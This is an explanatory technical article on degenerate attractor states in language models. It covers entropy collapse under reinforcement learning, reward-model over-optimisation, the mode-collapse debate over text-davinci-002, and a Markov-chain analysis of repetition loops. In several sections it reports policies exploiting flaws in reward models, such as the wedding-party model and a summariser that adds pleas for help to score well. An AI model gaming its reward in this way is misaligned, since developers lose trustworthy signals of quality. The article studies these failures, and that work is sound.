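# Degenerate attractor states in language models trained by reinforcement learning and in long-running agents

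## What it means for a language model to get stuck

A degenerate attractor state in a language model is a narrow set of outputs or behaviours that the model reaches from many different starting points and rarely leaves. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, an attractor is a region that nearby paths enter and stay in despite small disturbances. "Degenerate" means that the narrowing is undesirable. The simplest case is a sentence that repeats until the output reaches its length limit. Other cases are harder to spot, such as an answer template that appears whatever the question, or a favourite subject. For example, an early model rewarded for cheerful text repeatedly steered its stories towards a wedding party. Agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as web searches and then reads the results, can also get stuck repeating the same command without making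 progress on the task.

Repetition in generated text is an old problem, but developers now train models with more reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of whatever scored well, and people leave agents running for longer. Whether either change makes models more likely to get stuck is both a mathematical and an empirical question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

### From probabilities to text

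A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate procedure called decoding uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

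*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares picking the next token to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one. Each token has a piece of the line as long as its probability, so a token with probability 0.45 is picked on 45% of throws. Most decoding settings resize the pieces before the throw. Sampling at temperature T divides every token's score by T, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the longest piece, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero.

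Truncated sampling removes the least probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. Truncation is meant to keep implausible tokens out of long texts. If these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as in Aboulalaâ's example, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one, and the model has to continue from that mistake.

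Each token a model outputs, good or bad, becomes part of its next input. A phrase that has already appeared can become more likely to appear again, and greedy decoding has no randomness to interrupt the repetition. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), identifies repetitive and overly predictable text as the usual failing of deterministic decoding.

The probabilities of the next token depend only on the context window, the most recent stretch of tokens that the network can take as input. A later section can therefore treat generation as a Markov chain, with absorbing states and mixing times. The text ends when the decoding procedure picks the stop token, which is an entry in the vocabulary, or when it reaches a maximum length, which operators usually set. A loop can normally end at any step, and how long it lasts depends on how much probability remains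 on the stop token and any other tokens that would break the loop.

### How training sets the probabilities

Developers train a modern model in stages. Few publish every stage, but the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from raw data to final version. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of each actual next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter rounds followed, one rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other in long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, all three stages together took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

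The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by keeping the next-token objective but training on prompts paired with good responses.

Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a network whose scores predict human judgements. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Alternatively, developers can train the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, as the Olmo team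 did with direct preference optimisation.

The last training stage for Olmo 3's reasoning models was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the output, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running tests on generated code. A reward model, by contrast, imitates human judgement and has errors that training can exploit. Over-optimisation means training against such an imperfect reward past the point where the intended quality starts to fall. An automatic checker is harder to fool, but its score covers only the properties it tests.

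In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token or action. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a task. Unlike supervised training, which has the model imitate text that somebody supplied, reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own rollouts, so anything the policy has stopped producing also drops out of its training data.

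The advantage of a rollout measures how much better it scored than the alternatives. One widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

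Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model),

where the reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. Without the penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie. With it, the best policy is a reweighted copy of the reference model: each output's old probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled to add up to one. The penalty is far from universal. Lambert notes that many training programs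 for reasoning models switch it off entirely.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.693, the entropy of a fair coin. Two tokens at 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.056, and a token with probability 1 gives zero. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines policy entropy as this quantity averaged over the token positions in the policy's own responses and over a set of prompts.

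The weight on the KL penalty, β, controls how far training can narrow the policy. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. A policy at 0.99/0.01 then has a KL divergence of 0.64 from it. If the favoured token has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, the best policy at β = 1 gives the favoured token a probability of 73%, so the other still appears 27% of the time. At β = 0.1, the favoured token's probability rises to 99.995%. A KL penalty with a small β can therefore allow nearly as much narrowing as no penalty.

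Average entropy per token can be misleading, though. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer are certain and one is a coin toss, the average entropy is 0.069, and the policy produces two different answers equally often. If the same entropy is spread evenly, so that each token has a probability of about 0.987 against a single alternative, the policy produces one answer nearly nine times in ten. Average entropy also doesn't measure differences in meaning. It is the same whether the coin toss is between "yes" and "no" or between "Sure" and "Certainly".

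### Text, weights, and an agent with its environment

"The model is stuck" can describe a text, a set of weights, or an agent together with whatever it acts on. Some hypothetical examples show the differences between these.

A single text can get stuck in a loop that ends with its context window. For example, a user asks for a recipe, and the model repeats "Stir the sauce until it thickens" forty times before the output hits its length limit. The next user makes the same request of the same model and gets a good recipe.

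Suppose someone asks a different model for a bedtime story in a hundred fresh sessions, and ninety-seven of the stories are about a lonely lighthouse keeper. Every story is fluent and ends properly. The narrowing is in the weights, so it affects every user until somebody retrains the model or restores an earlier version. More training of the same kind may not help. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on failed training runs, explains that when the policy concentrates, the rollouts in a group become alike and earn similar rewards, so the advantages that should drive learning shrink towards zero.

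Finally, an agent is trying to book a train ticket, but the timetable page returns an error because the site requires a login. The agent reloads the page, gets the same error, and reloads again. Its written comments vary ("the page may have been slow", "a refresh should fix this"), but the action and the result stay the same. The loop depends on the website's response as much as on the model.

Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to another. For example, looping text is poor evidence of collapsed weights. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a small reasoning model looped in 30% of its greedy responses to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping without changing the weights, so other continuations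 were still available but greedy decoding did not select them.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A program that counts repeated phrases would flag none of the lighthouse stories, because the repetition is visible only across sessions. With agents, policy entropy can even be higher in one that stays stuck than in one that gets free. For example, an agent that can phrase a search a hundred ways is still stuck if every phrasing returns the same empty page, but one that always does the same thing gets free as soon as the website works again.

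These failures are still plausibly linked. Collapsed weights leave less probability on the tokens that would break a text loop, and an agent's failed attempts pile up in its context window much as a repeated sentence does. But the strength of these links has to be measured, because we can't tell from an entropy curve for training on mathematics problems how often an agent will reload a broken page.

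### When narrowing is wanted

A model that always answers "What is 7 × 8?" with "56" has an entropy close to zero, but nobody would call it degenerate. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight kinds by what would count as a meaningful difference between two responses. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has only one correct answer, while a request to name any Spanish-speaking country has several. Rolls of an imaginary die should vary over all six faces. A mathematics problem allows several methods but one result, and riddles can differ in almost everything. On this view, a model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke has narrowed badly.

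Different wording is only a rough sign that two responses give different answers. In a small study, Jain and colleagues had people judge whether pairs of responses differed meaningfully. Ratings from language models that applied the eight-way scheme correlated with those judgements at 0.90 or higher, while a measure based on vocabulary overlap stayed below 0.7.

The two kinds of narrowing occur together in training runs. In runs on 11 base models, Cui and colleagues found that policy entropy fell towards zero while accuracy on mathematics and coding problems rose. About three quarters of each change came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. Some of the lost entropy was surely probability on wrong answers, which is not worth recovering. Cui and colleagues still regard the loss as harmful, because accuracy levelled off once the entropy had run out. It is less clear whether low entropy causes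 the plateau or only accompanies it, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on that question as conflicting.

There is some reason to preserve a range of likely outputs even when a task has one best output. Korbak and colleagues concede that a user may care only about the single best translation or summary, but argue that the full distribution also carries information about how uncertain the model is. Collapse seems to damage that information. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that more severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matched less closely how often it was right.

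Narrowing that is harmless in use can also be harmful during training. A model that solves a set of arithmetic problems by the same method every time may give reliable answers, but it is a poor candidate for further reinforcement learning on those problems. If the method fails on harder problems and no rollout tries another, training has no better method to reinforce.

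## Early reports of models trained too hard against a reward

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) gives an approximate retelling of how OpenAI accidentally produced the wedding-party model. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, heard the story from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training against a reward model. OpenAI staff had trained a GPT model too long or too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever prompt they then gave it, the continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The story usually got there by a believable route, but at least once the model ended the story in the prompt, produced a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

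The staff tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so the account doesn't show how the model would have responded to other kinds of prompts, such as a tax question. It also includes no counts or training settings. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated further.

Christiano's own explanation is that the reward depended only on the sentiment of the continuation, and the model that scored sentiment was weak. It was probably far more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding got the highest score however the story began. On this account, weddings only had to score a little higher than the alternatives, and a later section derives why a small advantage can be enough. The explanation also fits the section break, since a policy rewarded only for sentiment isn't penalized for abandoning the plot. Janus predicted that such breaks would become more common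 with further training and when the prompt couldn't lead quickly to a wedding, but offered no test of either prediction.

### A summariser with one template

A better documented case comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained models to summarise posts from Reddit, where many people ask for advice. The reward included a KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing to a single mode and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training.

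To test what happens when the penalty is too weak, they also trained policies with a range of penalty weights against an early version of their reward model, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's ratings fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

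The paper prints eight summaries from a badly over-optimised policy. The summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting" and some spelling of the non-word "thoghtwise", and all end with a plea such as "pls halp". Each summary still has roughly the right people and problem from its post, fitted into the same template, whereas in the wedding model the subject itself was fixed.

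This policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the starting model. For a summary of roughly 50 tokens, that is about 5 per token, so the policy typically gave each token it produced around e⁵, or 150, times the probability the starting model would have given it. Slightly over-optimizing in an ordinary training run would not produce a divergence this large.

The template's pleas for help may exploit a flaw in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for a larger reward model. The over-optimised policy had trained against a reward model of the smaller size, but the paper doesn't connect the two results, and they may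 come from different versions of the reward model. The paper also doesn't explain the misspellings.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Human ratings are too expensive for mapping the whole path from improvement to decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model and treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. From these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. They plotted both scores, proxy and gold, against the distance from the initial policy, defined as

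d = √KL(policy, initial policy).

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There the formula was R(d) = d(α − βd). In both, α governs the early gain and β the later decline. Setting the slope of the first formula to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. The proxy score meanwhile keeps climbing, so a developer who watches only the proxy gets no warning.

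Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models gave a smaller β, meaning the gold score declined more slowly. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending the training run early would. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

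Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference policy brings no more improvement, so doubling the useful budget requires squaring the number of comparisons.

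All of these curves track average quality, and a policy's gold score could fall while it produces many different bad answers. The evidence that over-optimisation also narrows the output therefore comes from samples like the eight summaries.

### Tests on text-davinci-002

In November 2022 Janus looked for the same kind of narrowing in text-davinci-002, a publicly available version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Prompted with "Are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer to this question, even when sampled at temperature 1. Many tokens had probabilities above 99%. Prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42.

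Similar answers alone would show only that the distribution is narrow, so Janus tested whether the template was an attractor by editing a reply partway through and letting the model continue with greedy decoding. Changing one word in the first sentence altered the next few phrases, but the text then returned to almost the same ending, that it is up to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. After a bigger edit, which had the reply explain that some people believe in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model reproduced the final sentence word for word. After one of the later edits, the model left the template and concluded that bugs are probably real, still with very high probability on nearly every token. Janus had found no comparable attractors in the base model, even at low temperature.

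Some readers suggested that the tuning had only lowered the model's effective temperature, in which case raising the sampling temperature should undo it. Raising it to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the samples soon became incoherent, but they still followed the template until the first nonsense token.

The softmax arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the template's next token has a probability of 0.99, one sensible alternative has 0.00995, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.00005 equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the template token still has a probability of 95%. At 1.9, it has 50%, the nonsense tokens together have 46%, and the sensible alternative has 4%. Each nonsense token is very improbable, but there are so many that flattening the distribution raises their combined probability far more than it raises the sensible alternative's.

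Janus contrasted text-davinci-002, which had separate attractors, with the wedding-party model, which had a single global one. In text-davinci-002, a question about bugs led to one template, a request for a random number led to another, and some prompts led to none. In the other model, every prompt anyone tried led to a wedding party. Janus suggested that RLHF might first create separate attractors, which then merge into one as optimisation continues.

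Christiano's explanation doesn't require any merging. The best response changes with the user's request if a model is rewarded for answering it, but stays the same for every prompt if the model is rewarded for cheerfulness. If this is right, an attractor is global mainly when the reward ignores the prompt, and more training needn't make other attractors global. The summariser is only one policy and can't settle the matter, but it seems to fit this explanation better. Its reward depended on the post, and its summaries still differed in content even when it was extremely far from the starting model.

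### The correction, and the dispute over RLHF

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but withdrew that claim within two weeks in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), after several sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the model with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the first model in the series trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

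The observations still held after the correction, but RLHF could have caused them only indirectly, if at all. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF and already used the templates, fine-tuning may have copied them. Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so outsiders could not check.

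In 2023, Janus's former employer, the AI safety company Conjecture, published a follow-up titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It compared the entropy of the next token in base, fine-tuned and RLHF models on several random-number prompts. Text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97, and base models did not consistently have higher entropy across the prompts. The post also retried one of Janus's examples, a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which the narrator kept walking out early. The older base model davinci gave the same ending in six of ten attempts, and three others fell into endless repetition. However, those attempts used a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output.

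The post gives a theoretical reason to expect this result. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty towards the earlier model, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, and two distributions with a small KL divergence can't differ much in entropy. The argument is sound for a strong penalty, but the earlier arithmetic for β showed that a weak one permits almost complete narrowing. The post also acknowledges that over-optimised policies have lower entropy and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report found worse calibration after RLHF.

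One reader replied that token entropy might not distinguish a model whose stories all end in a wedding party. If each story takes a different, wacky route there, the model may be as uncertain about each next token as any other model is. The same reader had found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, the opposite of what the random-number prompts suggested. The reader proposed comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. The post's author had already tried this and given up because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

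The random-number results do not seem to answer this objection. A random integer is almost the only kind of output for which the entropy of a single token captures all the variety that matters. Most of the variety in stories and poems lies in combinations of many tokens, and the follow-up had no working measure of that.

Christiano questioned whether the narrowing was a fault at all. He argued that if a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, the intended behaviour is to answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in the rest. This is a fair defence of a fixed answer to a factual question, but not of the preference for 97. Christiano agreed that it is very hard for a policy to learn to randomise when the reward model scores one response at a time.

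### What single cases can establish

One case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The summariser is the best proof, because its samples are public and the same paper measures the decline in human ratings. None of the cases shows how often ordinary training ends this way, and counting them would help little, because people remembered the wedding party for its strangeness and Janus picked prompts that had already produced odd results.

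If a model returns to its original reply after someone edits it, that is stronger evidence of an attractor than a collection of similar answers, because it tests the stability that the word "attractor" implies. This test can be done on a single model from outside, but finding the cause can't. For months, for example, people who knew text-davinci-002's behaviour well were wrong about how OpenAI had trained it. A commenter on the correction suggested training several models by different methods on known data and comparing them.

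## Repetition as a Markov chain: absorbing states, mixing times and escape

Markov chain theory quantifies the stability that Janus looked for in the editing test by calculating how likely a text is to leave a loop and how long it is likely to stay there. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. A piece in a simple board game moves this way, because its next square depends only on its current square and the dice.

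The state of a language model must include more than the last token. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) started from the simplification that each word depends only on the word before it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) objected that one word of context is too little, because real models become more likely to repeat a whole sentence once it has appeared. Defining the state as everything the model can see resolves this objection.

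### The contents of the window as the state

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, consider a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window that holds K tokens. Every possible content of the window, of any length up to K, is one state. The model adds each new token to the right-hand end of the window and, if the window was already full, drops the oldest token from the left. The next token depends only on the window's contents, so the process is exactly a Markov chain as long as the weights and decoding settings stay fixed.

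The number of states is roughly T^K. For GPT-3, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (T) and a context window of 2,048 tokens (K), that is around 10^9628. Some of the results below require only that this number is finite.

A window that isn't full yet only gets longer, so the chain never returns to it. Full windows behave differently. Under full sampling, which truncates nothing, every token has a positive probability, so the chain can get from any full window to any other in K steps by happening to pick the right tokens in order. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities over windows that another step leaves unchanged. Whatever the prompt, the distribution of the window's contents approaches this one as generation continues. They also bound the speed. After n steps, the probability of being in any particular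 window differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps, and ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. The bound shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε with each new window's worth of text.

They tried this on a tiny model with a vocabulary of 0 and 1 and a window of three digits, which gives 14 states. They trained it on a sequence of 40 digits. Each digit is 0 if the previous three add up to an even number and 1 otherwise. At temperature 1, the chain took about 300 steps to converge to its stationary distribution. At temperature 2 it took about 30, and at temperature 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps.

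Under softmax sampling, temperature strongly affects how often the model breaks the rule. If a digit that breaks the rule has a probability of 1% at temperature 1, it has a probability of 9% at temperature 2 and about one in ten billion at 0.2. Following the rule produces a cycle, since 0, 0, 1 continues with 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. A model that almost never breaks the rule keeps passing through the same four windows, so even after a million steps its position in the cycle still depends on where it started.

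### Loops with no exit

A Markov chain never leaves an absorbing state once it enters one. A text loop passes through several states because the window changes with every token, so its equivalent of an absorbing state is a closed set of windows that the chain cycles through forever.

Greedy decoding with a sliding window always ends up in such a set unless it stops. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, gives a short proof. There are finitely many possible windows, so if the text never stops, some window must occur twice. Greedy decoding always continues a given window in the same way, so the text between the two occurrences repeats forever.

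Pakniyat concludes that repetitive looping under greedy decoding follows directly from deterministic rules acting on finitely many states, but this doesn't explain why real loops are so short and start so early. For a model of GPT-3's size, the proof only guarantees a repeat within about 10^9628 tokens, and the cycle could be nearly that long. Real loops are often a sentence long and start within a few hundred tokens, which happens only if the model favours what it has just written.

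Short cycles also appear when the state is a sentence rather than a window. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had models paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, the sentence usually settled within a few rounds into one fixed wording or a short cycle of near-paraphrases. The wording or cycle differed between models. Sampling delayed the first return to an earlier sentence.

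A greedy loop can still end before the context window is full. Each repetition lengthens the context, which puts the chain in a new state where the most probable token may be different. A model might write a sentence ten times and then move on.

Truncated sampling can also remove every exit from a loop, even though it is random. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, find that under top-p sampling with p above 0.5, the token that continues the loop is the only remaining candidate exactly when its probability before truncation is at least p. They call such a position locked. If every position in the loop is locked and stays locked as the repetitions continue, the loop never ends.

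Truncation can make a short-lived loop permanent. Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token sentence, and each token has a probability of 0.92. Under full sampling, the model completes another copy with probability 0.92^20, or 19%, so the loop usually ends before the next copy is complete. Top-p sampling at 0.9 raises each token's probability to 1, so the same loop never ends. Some software applies the temperature before truncating, so at low temperatures this also happens to tokens with lower original probabilities. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, top-p 0.9 raises the probability to 1 for any token that started at 0.823 or higher.

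Chen and Wang tested how often real models meet this condition by giving eleven open models prompts containing up to 200 copies of a short text. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies, but none were under full sampling. Because the experimenters supplied the repetition, these percentages describe models already in a loop, not how often models enter one.

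### The stop token as an absorbing state

One absorbing state, the stop token, is desirable. Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) note in *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models* that a chain with an absorbing state is never irreducible, meaning it can't get from every state to every other. The uniqueness result of Zekri and colleagues therefore applies to a model that keeps writing indefinitely. For a model that can stop, the question is whether and how soon it reaches the stop token.

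Under full sampling, a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, eventually produces the stop token with probability 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves this by showing that the scores a transformer of fixed depth gives to tokens stay within fixed limits, however long the input. The stop token's probability therefore never falls below some positive number c, and the chance that a text is still running after n tokens is at most (1 − c)^n, which goes to zero. So under full sampling a loop is never absorbing, but it can be metastable, meaning that the chain can leave but very rarely does. Because c may be tiny, the proof gives no useful limit on how long the text may run.

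Truncation removes the guarantee that a text will end. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) constructed a network that ranks the stop token last at every step. With full sampling, its texts end with probability 1. With greedy decoding, top-k or top-p sampling, or beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once, the stop token may never be selected, and the text then never ends. For top-k and top-p sampling, they prevent this by keeping the stop token among the candidate tokens at every step.

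This restores the guarantee that generation eventually ends, but doesn't ensure that it ends soon. If the stop token has a probability of one in a million at each step of a loop and there is no other way out, the loop lasts a million tokens on average.

### How long a metastable loop lasts

Let q be the probability that the text leaves the loop during one repetition. If q is constant, the probability of still looping after n repetitions is (1 − q)^n, and the loop lasts 1/q repetitions on average, counting the one in which it ends. If q is 1%, the average is 100 repetitions, and 22% of loops last longer than 150 repetitions, or 3,000 tokens if the repeated text is a 20-token sentence. If q is 0.1%, 86% of loops last longer than that.

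But q usually isn't constant. A model tends to become more confident in a sentence as it repeats it, as a later section describes, and the escape probability falls. If it is q₁ in the first repetition, q₂ in the second and so on, the chance of still looping after n repetitions is the product

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) ⋯ (1 − qₙ).

Suppose the escape probability at repetition k is 1/(k + 1). The probability that a loop survives n repetitions is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ⋯ × n/(n + 1), which simplifies to 1/(n + 1). After 99 repetitions, one loop in a hundred is still going. This probability falls to zero as n grows, so every loop eventually ends, but the mean length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯, which is infinite because rare, very long loops dominate the average.

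Now suppose the escape probability halves each time, so that at repetition k it is 2^−k. It again starts at a half, but the probability of still being in the loop levels off at about 0.29. This means about 29% of loops never end, even though escape is possible at every repetition.

Exit is certain exactly when the escape probabilities add up to infinity, provided none of them equals 1. Du and colleagues derive this rule for the stop token, and Chen and Wang derive it for loops. Exit is therefore certain if the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ⋯, whose sum grows without limit, but not if they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ⋯, whose sum never exceeds 1. Du and colleagues built a small recurrent network whose stop probability falls roughly as fast as e^−t at step t, and about 30% of its texts never end.

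An infinite mean length therefore doesn't prove that a loop has no exit. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) argues that greedy decoding cannot break out of a loop because the expected escape time is infinite. Greedy decoding does stay in a loop that has become periodic, but this is because every escape probability is zero. Loops with an escape probability of 1/(k + 1) also have an infinite mean length, and all of them end.

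A finite context window changes both calculations. Once repeated copies fill the window, each new copy pushes out an identical old one and leaves the window's contents unchanged. The model therefore gives the same probabilities after every repetition, so the escape probability per repetition is constant. If tokens are sampled from the full distribution, that probability is also positive, so escape is certain and the mean time to escape is finite.

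How much this helps depends on where the escape probability stops falling. A window of 100,000 tokens holds 5,000 copies of a 20-token sentence. If the escape probability has fallen as 1/(k + 1), it levels off at about 1 in 5,000, and the mean length of a loop, counted from its start, drops from infinity to about ten repetitions. If it has halved with each repetition, it levels off at 2^−5000, and a loop that has filled the window will last about 10^1505 more repetitions on average. Many systems end the text when the window is full instead of sliding it, so the phase with constant escape probability never begins.

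Measured escape probabilities lie between these extremes. In Chen and Wang's experiment, after 200 copies under full sampling, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy ranged from 10% for Llama-3.2-3B to about 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. If these values stayed constant, the loop would last another 10 repetitions on average for the Llama model and 6,300 for the Qwen model. For a 20-token sentence, 6,300 repetitions is about 126,000 tokens, more than most operators would allow in a single answer.

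For outputs of ordinary length, it may matter little whether a loop is absorbing or only metastable. Chen and Wang also had two models write structured outputs, such as tables and lists, of up to 3,000 tokens. They counted a loop when a span of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and the repeats covered at least 60 tokens. With the recommended truncation settings and a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the limit in 59 of 360 outputs and Llama-3.1-8B in 54. With truncation off, so that no loop could be absorbing, the counts were 53 and 40. With truncation off and the temperature raised to 1, they fell to 24 and 0.

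### Bottlenecks and the two-state chain

The same arithmetic applies to any set of states that is hard to leave, such as all windows that contain a particular answer template. Let A be the set and π(A) its weight, which is the share of time the chain spends in A in the long run. Let Q be the probability that a chain in its stationary distribution is in A now and outside A one step later. The bottleneck ratio is

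Φ(A) = Q / π(A),

the chance of leaving in the next step given that the chain is in A.

A chain that starts in A can be outside A after t steps only if it left at one of those steps. *Slow mixing of Gibbs sampling for the quantum Curie-Weiss model* (2026), a physics paper that briefly reviews this theory, uses this fact to show that for at least one starting state in A, the chance of being outside after t steps is at most t × Φ(A). If the chance of leaving, Φ(A), is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of being outside after 1,000 tokens from such a state is at most 10%.

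This leads to a lower bound on the mixing time, the number of steps a chain needs before its distribution hardly depends on where it started. By the usual convention, the chain has mixed when, from every start, the probability of any set of states is within 1/4 of its stationary value. If A has a weight of at most a half, a stationary chain is outside A at least half the time, so a mixed chain must be outside with a probability of at least 1/4. That requires t × Φ(A) ≥ 1/4, and so

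mixing time ≥ 1 / (4Φ(A)).

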